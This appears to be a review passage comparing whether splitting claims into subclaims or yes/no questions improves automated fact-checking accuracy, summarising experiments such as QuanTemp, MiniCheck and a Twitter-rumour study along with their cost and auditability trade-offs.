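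Systems do not always treat inconclusive evidence consistently. In the search prompts that Iqbal and colleagues use, a specific medical statement counts as false if the evidence neither clearly supports nor refutes it. But if the system runs out of searches, the last prompt tells the model to abstain unless it has concrete evidence against the statement. The same gap in the evidence can therefore lead to "false" or to no verdict, depending on when the model stops. Roy Dipta and colleagues' model is inconsistent in a different way, since it can answer "I don't know" to a question but must still choose "supported" or "refuted" for the claim.

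### How a reader can audit the result

To audit a verdict, a reader needs each question with its answer, polarity and weight, the passage behind the answer, and the rule that combines the answers. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* records much of this. Its model lists the passages it used and labels each one as supporting or refuting the claim, with a confidence score. The software accepts a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if at least one passage has the matching label with a confidence of 0.6 or more. For "supported", the model must also mark the evidence as covering everything the claim asserts. These checks catch verdicts without a source, but they depend on the model's interpretation of the passages, so a reader should still read the decisive ones.

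With a fixed rule, the reader can change one answer at a time and recalculate the score. Someone who considers murder a fair stand-in for violent crime would change the fourth answer about Biden's claim to "yes", which would raise the score to 3/4 and the label to "mostly true". Changing one of the literal answers to "no" would lower the score to 1/4 and the label to "false". Since any of the answers can change the verdict, the source for each is worth checking.

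The same test works on a classifier or a language model, but the reader has to run the model again with the changed answer. If the verdict stays the same after a decisive answer changes, the model probably did not base it on the answers. Even a verdict that depends on the answers may be wrong because of a poor search or a missing question. For such cases, Chen and colleagues propose a tool that first shows a fact-checker the summaries and the suggested verdict. A fact-checker who is not satisfied can then open the subquestions, search again and get new summaries, as many times as necessary.

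## When splitting a claim improves the verdict and when it harms it

A verdict with an answer for each part is easier to audit than a single label, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. Splitting a claim gives the checker simpler statements to verify, but it also adds chances for error and can lose the relation between the parts. Researchers who compared verdicts on split and whole claims got conflicting results. Their tests differ in the claims, splitting method, evidence source and verdict model, often all at once.

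### A gain on numerical claims

V and colleagues reported one of the clearest gains from yes/no questions, on the numerical claims in QuanTemp. They had GPT-3.5 write questions in the style of ClaimDecomp and used them to pick three snippets of evidence per claim. They then fine-tuned a small language model, RoBERTa-large, to read the claim, the questions and the snippets and answer "true", "false" or "conflicting". For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on the claim and the three snippets that best matched the claim itself. Both versions read three snippets from the same store of 423,320, so the questions did not give the model more evidence.

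| F1 score | Whole claim | With yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | 51.6 | 51.8 |
| "False" | 70.6 | 79.8 |
| "Conflicting" | 35.3 | 39.7 |
| Macro-F1 | 52.5 | 57.1 |

About two thirds of the rise in macro-F1 comes from "false" claims, although V and colleagues emphasise the improvement on "conflicting" ones. The whole-claim version was weak on the "false" label, with an F1 of 70.6, whereas always answering "false" would give 72.6.

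Macro-F1 rose most for claims that compare quantities, from 40.7 to 53.6, and by only about one point for claims about dates and times. This makes sense if the questions mainly help to find evidence, because a comparison needs at least two figures and a single search can easily miss one. But the model also saw the questions when it gave its verdict, so we can't tell whether the gain came from better evidence or better guidance. The kind of splitting mattered too. ProgramFC, which writes a small program of checks, also supplied three snippets per claim but reached a macro-F1 of only 53.4.

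### No gain on the same claims with another model

Chungkham and colleagues tested yes/no questions on the same collection and found no such benefit. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, to write ten lines of reasoning for each claim, each ending in a verdict. They chose among the ten verdicts in two ways, by majority vote and by "best of N", which uses a smaller model trained to score lines of reasoning and takes the verdict of the highest-scoring one.

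| Choice of verdict | Questions | "True" F1 | "False" F1 | "Conflicting" F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No | 34.9 | 68.6 | 35.1 | 46.2 |
| Majority vote | Yes | 37.5 | 69.3 | 32.3 | 46.4 |
| Best of ten | No | 44.2 | 75.3 | 40.3 | 53.2 |
| Best of ten | Yes | 43.8 | 76.3 | 35.2 | 51.8 |

The questions made almost no difference to the majority vote and lowered the best-of-ten score by about 1.5 points. In both cases the loss was on "conflicting" claims, where V and colleagues had found a gain. Chungkham and colleagues blame questions about side issues for drawing the model away from the point of the claim.

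They also suggest that sampling makes splitting redundant. Ten attempts at a claim tend to cover different aspects of it, as subquestions are meant to do, and the scoring model needs only one attempt that weighs them properly. For a claim about the Republican Party's 1956 platform, nine of the ten attempts ended in "conflicting", and the scoring model picked the one that correctly ended in "true". A perfect scoring model would reach a macro-F1 of 72.9, compared with 44.8 for a single attempt, so the ten attempts often include a correct verdict without subquestions.

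If sampling makes splitting redundant, splitting should help when the model makes only one attempt. Chungkham (2025) tested this with four models on QuanTemp in a master's thesis, *Improving reasoning of Large Language Models for fact checking real-world complex claims*.

| Model | Macro-F1, whole claim | Macro-F1, with questions | Change in "true" F1 | Change in "conflicting" F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
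| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.2 | 45.1 | −9.5 | +8.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39.1 | 46.4 | +0.6 | +22.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 42.3 | 43.3 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 51.3 | 52.3 | −6.3 | +8.6 |

It is plausible that sampling makes the subquestions redundant, but these results don't confirm it. With Llama-3.1-8B, the subquestions produced no overall gain for sampling to replace. They made the model better at recognising "conflicting" claims and worse at recognising true ones, the reverse of what happened in the majority vote. The two experiments also gave the model different amounts of evidence, ten snippets in the thesis and three in the later paper. In the thesis, the scoring model learned from reasoning written without subquestions. If the paper used the same scoring model in both conditions, that could explain part of the best-of-ten loss.

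### Almost no change when the document is supplied

In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) tested splitting on about 13,000 claims, most of them sentences written by language models. Each claim came with a document to check it against, so the test involved no search. They split most claims into two to four facts, checked each fact against the document, and counted a claim as supported only if every fact was.

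When claims were split, GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 75.3 to 75.6, while the cost of running it rose from $107 to $212. The balanced accuracy of seven smaller checkers changed by between −3.3 and +1.2 points. Because splitting multiplied time and cost by two to four, depending on the dataset, Tang and colleagues advise against it until it clearly improves accuracy.

This is compatible with the QuanTemp result. Tang and colleagues assume that a single document can settle each claim, and they note that a checker may still need to split a claim to find the evidence. Their test therefore leaves out the search for evidence, which is the main reason to expect splitting to help with numerical claims.

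### What can go wrong in the split

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compares three prompts for splitting text into subclaims. The FActScore prompt is meant to produce the smallest possible facts, VeriScore keeps only verifiable facts, and Wice also lists separate facts. The table shows balanced accuracy for sentences from Wikipedia and for longer ChatGPT answers.

| Text and checker | Whole | VeriScore | Wice | FActScore |
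|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia, MiniCheck-7B | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT, MiniCheck-7B | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

To find out why splitting made verdicts worse, Hu and colleagues read cases where the verdict on the whole text was right but the verdict on the parts was wrong, and found four kinds of error.

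- **Omission.** The split drops a detail, or a relation such as cause or contrast. Splitting Biden's claim about crime into its two figures loses the comparison between them.
- **Ambiguity.** A subclaim makes no sense by itself. A text about the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter produced "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which doesn't name the aircraft or what the factor affects.
- **Over-splitting.** The list repeats information or breaks simple facts into fragments.
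- **Altered meaning.** A subclaim adds or changes something.

FActScore's lists had many more over-splitting errors, while VeriScore's tended to leave out context. A prompt that fixes one problem can therefore cause another.

Hu and colleagues describe the trade-off with a simple model. Let *A*(*k*) be the checker's accuracy on text of complexity *k*, with *k*ₒ for the original and *k*_d for its parts. Let *e*ᵣ be the error rate of one search, and *E* the combined error from splitting and from several searches. Splitting helps when

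*A*(*k*_d)(1 − *E*) > *A*(*k*ₒ)(1 − *e*ᵣ).

Suppose *e*ᵣ is 5% and *E* is 15%. With these errors included, splitting raises the accuracy of a weak checker that is right on 60% of whole claims and 75% of parts from 57% to about 64%. It lowers the accuracy of a strong checker that is right on 85% of whole claims and 90% of parts from about 81% to 76.5%. These numbers are illustrative because Hu and colleagues did not measure the error terms separately.

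The model was tested on passages made by joining one to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers. GPT-4o split each passage into a set number of subclaims. For five-sentence passages, the model's F1 was 0.75 without splitting, 0.86 with three or four subclaims and 0.79 with nine. For single sentences, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine subclaims. The best number of subclaims never exceeded the number of sentences.

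That limit makes sense for passages made of separate statements, but it can't be a rule for subquestions. A politician's sentence may be short and still depend on several unstated premises. Hu and colleagues included claims from ClaimDecomp in their tests, but they split them into statements rather than questions.

### Aligned and shared evidence

To find out why the results conflict, Akhter and colleagues varied the evidence separately from the splitting. They used 399 Twitter rumours from five news events, with evidence from news articles published within two days of each event. GPT-3.5 split the rumours into 1,169 subclaims, which people checked. Three doctoral students labelled each subclaim "true", "false" or "unverified" and marked the sentences that justified the label.

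Those marked sentences are aligned evidence, because a person selected them for one subclaim. With shared evidence, the prompt repeats all the rumour's evidence after every subclaim. Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model from 2025, gave the verdicts. Akhter and colleagues left out the rumours that were themselves "unverified", about 31% of the total, so the model had to choose between "true" and "false". In the table, "gold labels" are the students' labels for the subclaims, and "predicted labels" are Qwen's.

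| Input for the verdict | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| Gold labels, shared evidence | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| Gold labels, aligned evidence | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| No labels, shared evidence | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| No labels, aligned evidence | 0.549 | 0.622 |
| Predicted labels, shared evidence | 0.434 | 0.441 |
| Predicted labels, aligned evidence | 0.596 | 0.643 |

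Splitting a claim gave clearly better verdicts than judging it whole when the model had gold labels for the parts and separate evidence for each. When the parts shared the same evidence, the gain in macro-F1 was small enough to be chance, even though the model still had the gold labels. Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only when each part has its own evidence and a reliable label.

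The best result is an upper limit because it relies on gold labels for the claim's parts. Those labels reveal much of the answer, and someone checking a new rumour wouldn't have them. Without them, aligned evidence lowered macro-F1 to 0.549, but balanced accuracy was still slightly higher than for the whole claim, so it isn't clear that the model did worse.

The rows with predicted labels are not directly comparable with the other rows because they come from a smaller test set, which seems to contain only about 55 rumours labelled "true" or "false". Still, a macro-F1 of 0.434 is very poor for a choice between two labels. The score of 0.596 with aligned evidence looks much better, but it depends on sentences that people selected.

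Akhter and colleagues also left out an important control, which was to give Qwen the whole claim with only the marked sentences. Removing irrelevant text might have improved the verdicts without any splitting, so we don't know how much of the gain came from splitting the claim.

Macro-F1 fell on two other collections when claims were split with shared evidence and no labels. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, each with six to ten sources, it fell from 0.755 to 0.688, and splitting turned roughly 20 correct verdicts wrong for every wrong one it fixed. On 163 claims from COVID-Fact, it fell from 0.737 to 0.725, which could be chance. Neither collection has aligned evidence, so these tests can't show whether alignment would have prevented the losses.

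All the parts in this study are statements that the rumour makes, not questions, and the splitting method was not designed to bring out what a rumour implies.

### Why abstaining did less damage than wrong answers

Akhter and colleagues compared how Qwen and a graph neural network labeled the subclaims. The network is a smaller model trained on the tweets, the articles and the links between them. Qwen labeled 24% of the subclaims false, although only about 9% were, and 72% of its "false" labels were wrong. The network labeled only 5% false and 35% "unverified".

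The network's labels were less accurate overall than Qwen's, with a macro-F1 of 46 compared with 57. But with aligned evidence, the final verdicts were almost equally good, scoring 0.584 with the network's labels and 0.596 with Qwen's. Akhter and colleagues think the network's tendency to answer "unverified" made up for its lower accuracy. A wrong "false" can lead the model to reject a true rumour, while "unverified" leaves it to rely on the evidence.

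This works only if the evidence is good. With shared evidence, macro-F1 was also about 0.44 with the network's labels. Abstaining also leaves false subclaims undetected, since the network identified only 4% of them. Its verdict scores varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.12), so the near-tie with Qwen is weak evidence that abstaining helps.

### Does evidence alignment explain the conflict?

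How well the evidence is matched to each part of the claim explains some of the difference in results. V and colleagues used the questions to select evidence and found a gain, and the earlier web-search experiment with ClaimDecomp claims also got better results by searching with subquestions. Tang and colleagues supplied the same document for every part and found almost no change. On MMM-Fact, repeating all the evidence after each subclaim made verdicts worse.

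But searching separately for each question isn't enough. In Chungkham's thesis, the claim and its questions each got an equal share of the ten snippets, and Llama-3.1-8B still did slightly worse with the questions than without them. A search may return snippets that don't answer the question, whereas the students in the rumour study had confirmed that their sentences answered theirs. Alignment in the stricter sense requires a person or a reliable model to check that the evidence bears on the question.

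### Do errors add up?

Wrong answers about the parts can make the verdict wrong even under a softer rule than requiring every part to hold. Hu and colleagues used the harmonic mean of the parts' scores, in which one low score has a large effect. If a checker gives three true subclaims scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, their ordinary average is 0.67, but their harmonic mean is about 0.42. That is below the cut-off of 0.5, so one mistake makes the whole claim count as unsupported.

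The number of subclaims doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy. On the Wikipedia sentences with MiniCheck-7B, FActScore made the most subclaims, 3.9 on average, and lost the most accuracy. But VeriScore made the fewest, 2.6, and still lost more than Wice, which made 3.1. This may be because VeriScore tends to leave things out.

Splitting errors are sometimes minor. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a method for checking answers about animal health, reports problems in 11 of 120 split passages that researchers inspected. Five of the 11 changed the meaning slightly, and three were not fully split. Correcting all 11 changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120.

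Other splits had more serious problems. Hu and colleagues asked a model to find and repair errors in the FActScore subclaims, and balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9 to 67.0. On the ClaimDecomp claims, the same repair raised it only from 58.1 to 58.6. Either the model could not repair those splits, or most errors on these political claims came from elsewhere, such as the search or the judgement of each part.

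The rumour study suggests that judgement is the problem. With shared evidence, macro-F1 fell from 0.587 to 0.434 when Qwen's labels replaced the gold labels, although the change of test set may explain part of the drop.

### Do irrelevant questions mislead the model?

Subquestions led to a wrong verdict on one example in Chungkham's thesis, the true claim that Senator Rand Paul's 2011 budget "included a big cut in the CDC", the US public health agency. Llama-3.1-8B got it right without subquestions. When it used them, it generated a subquestion about whether the cut had ever taken effect, found no answer and chose "conflicting", even though the claim was only about what Paul had proposed.

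None of the three subquestions covers whether the cut took effect. Two are rewordings of the same question, whether the proposed budget reduced the agency's funding. The model seems to have inferred a difference between them that doesn't exist. Removing duplicates might therefore have prevented this error as effectively as filtering for relevance.

Chungkham read 40 true claims that the model had misjudged when using subquestions, and attributed 24 of the errors to this sort of overthinking and another 12 to irrelevant evidence. The model also misjudged many true claims without subquestions, so it would probably have misjudged some of the 24 anyway.

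A better test would be to remove the unnecessary questions and run the model again. Chen and colleagues did something similar in 2022. They reached verdicts by counting "yes" answers, and these improved greatly when they removed irrelevant questions. The effect may be smaller for a language model, which can ignore irrelevant answers that a counting rule would include.

Chungkham also tried splitting only the claims that a classifier predicted would need it. With Llama-3.1-8B, this gave a macro-F1 of 47.7, compared with 46.2 for splitting none and 45.1 for splitting all. Splitting only the claims whose correct label was "conflicting" would have given 52.9. Selective splitting is promising, but in practice the correct labels can't be used to choose which claims to split, because they are what the system has to predict.

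### Do stronger models split claims internally?

A capable model may consider each part of a claim without being told to, in which case an explicit list would add little. MiniCheck provides the best evidence that models can learn this. Tang and colleagues trained small models on artificial claims that contained several facts, paired with documents in which two sentences together supported each fact. They removed one of these sentences so that a single fact lost its support. A model has to check every fact to label such examples correctly.

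The best of these models, with 770 million parameters, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7 on whole claims, almost as high as GPT-4's. Splitting the claims lowered its score by 1.4 points. A model that has learned to check all the parts of a claim at once seems to gain nothing from checking them separately, at least when it has the right document.

Hu and colleagues find that splitting generally helps weaker checkers and harms stronger ones. On the Wikipedia sentences, two of the three prompts helped AlignScore, the weaker checker, and all three harmed MiniCheck-7B. But among the seven small checkers that Tang and colleagues tested with splitting, the weakest, SummaC-CV, lost the most. In Chungkham's thesis, GPT-3.5-turbo gained the most from questions, mainly because it almost never used the label "conflicting" correctly without them. Whether splitting helps seems to depend more on how well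 a model handles the particular task than on its general ability.

The best subclaim size also varies between checkers. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that one 7-billion-parameter Llama model was most confident when each subclaim contained two facts. They trained a small program to keep splitting a claim only while this made the checker more confident. This raised accuracy by an average of 0.12 on a 0-to-1 scale compared with fixed prompts. The checkers were small and fairly old, so the preferred sizes probably don't apply to current models.

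A limited search found no test that compares split and whole claims using a frontier model from 2026. The August 2026 experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 varied only the evidence. Newer models are probably better at considering several parts at once, so splitting would help them less when they judge text they already have. But they are probably also better at writing and answering subquestions, so the overall benefit of splitting could rise or fall. They would still need to search for facts that aren't in the first set of documents.

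### Accuracy, cost and inspectability

Splitting a claim isn't a good default if accuracy is the only concern. It made little difference to GPT-4, and elsewhere its effects ranged from clear gains to clear losses. DecomposeRL did better than judging the claim directly, but only after training, and eight existing splitting methods did worse on familiar kinds of claims. Splitting is easier to justify when the checker still has to find the evidence.

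None of these experiments properly tests claims that are accurate but misleading. The closest evidence is from the "conflicting" label in QuanTemp, which covers claims that lack context as well as claims that are partly false. Questions improved F1 on this label in V and colleagues' test and with all four models in the thesis, but reduced it in both later sampling experiments. This suggests that questions can help with such claims, but not reliably.

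The amount of extra work depends on what the system repeats. If it reads *L* words of evidence for each of *m* subclaims, it reads *mL* words instead of *L*. The rumours had about 2.9 subclaims each, so using all the evidence for every subclaim nearly triples the reading. Evidence aligned to each subclaim is much shorter, but someone has to select it. Long texts add further work. Tang and colleagues note that a biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 facts, so comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

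For a single important claim, the extra computing cost hardly matters. In the MiniCheck test, GPT-4 cost about 0.8 cents per claim without splitting and 1.6 cents with it. The time someone spends reading a long list of answers probably costs more. For a service that checks millions of statements, doubling the bill is hard to justify without a gain in accuracy.

When splitting a claim doesn't change accuracy, the best reason to do it is that readers can inspect the verdict on each part. According to one rumour, a Germanwings jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France. There were 150 people on board, so the subclaim about the number is false, but the rumour as a whole counts as true because the crash did happen. With a label for each part, a reader can see the error and decide how much it matters. Tang and colleagues also recommend splitting to locate errors, since their models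 give only a score.

The list is useful as an explanation only if the verdict depends on it. In the rumour study, the prompt for gold labels and aligned evidence includes an instruction not to trust the subclaim labels blindly, so Qwen can reach a verdict that contradicts them. This instruction is sensible when labels may be wrong, but a reader could mistake the labels for the model's reasons. Akhter and colleagues leave open whether such lists help journalists or just give them more to read. In the earlier tests of briefs, questions and answers saved crowdworkers time but also led many of them to skip their own search.

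### Choosing whether to split

It makes sense to judge a claim whole when it is short, one reliable document covers all of it, and the model already does well on similar claims. It also makes sense when the checker can't find separate evidence for the parts, because repeating the same evidence under each part did more harm than good. If the claim depends on a cause or a comparison, any subquestions should include one about that relation.

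Splitting is more likely to help when different facts require different sources, as with claims that compare quantities, or when a long text makes several separate statements. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* shows that when the model left a multi-part statement unsplit, the checker sometimes accepted the whole statement on evidence for only some of its parts.

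A claim that may be accurate but misleading should be checked with implied questions, even if a model can verify its wording in one step. V and colleagues give the example of a claim that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, spends four times as much to detain a person for a year as a public school spends on a student. The costs could be right, but the comparison suggests that people spend a year or more in detention, which they usually don't. Splitting the claim only into its stated costs would miss this, so a checker also has to ask how long people are usually detained.

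When it isn't clear whether to split a claim, the checker can judge it whole and then check it again with a short list of questions. If the two verdicts differ, the checker should find the answer that caused the difference and read its source. The first verdict can stand if that answer is wrong or irrelevant, but if the answer is right and important, the claim needed splitting.
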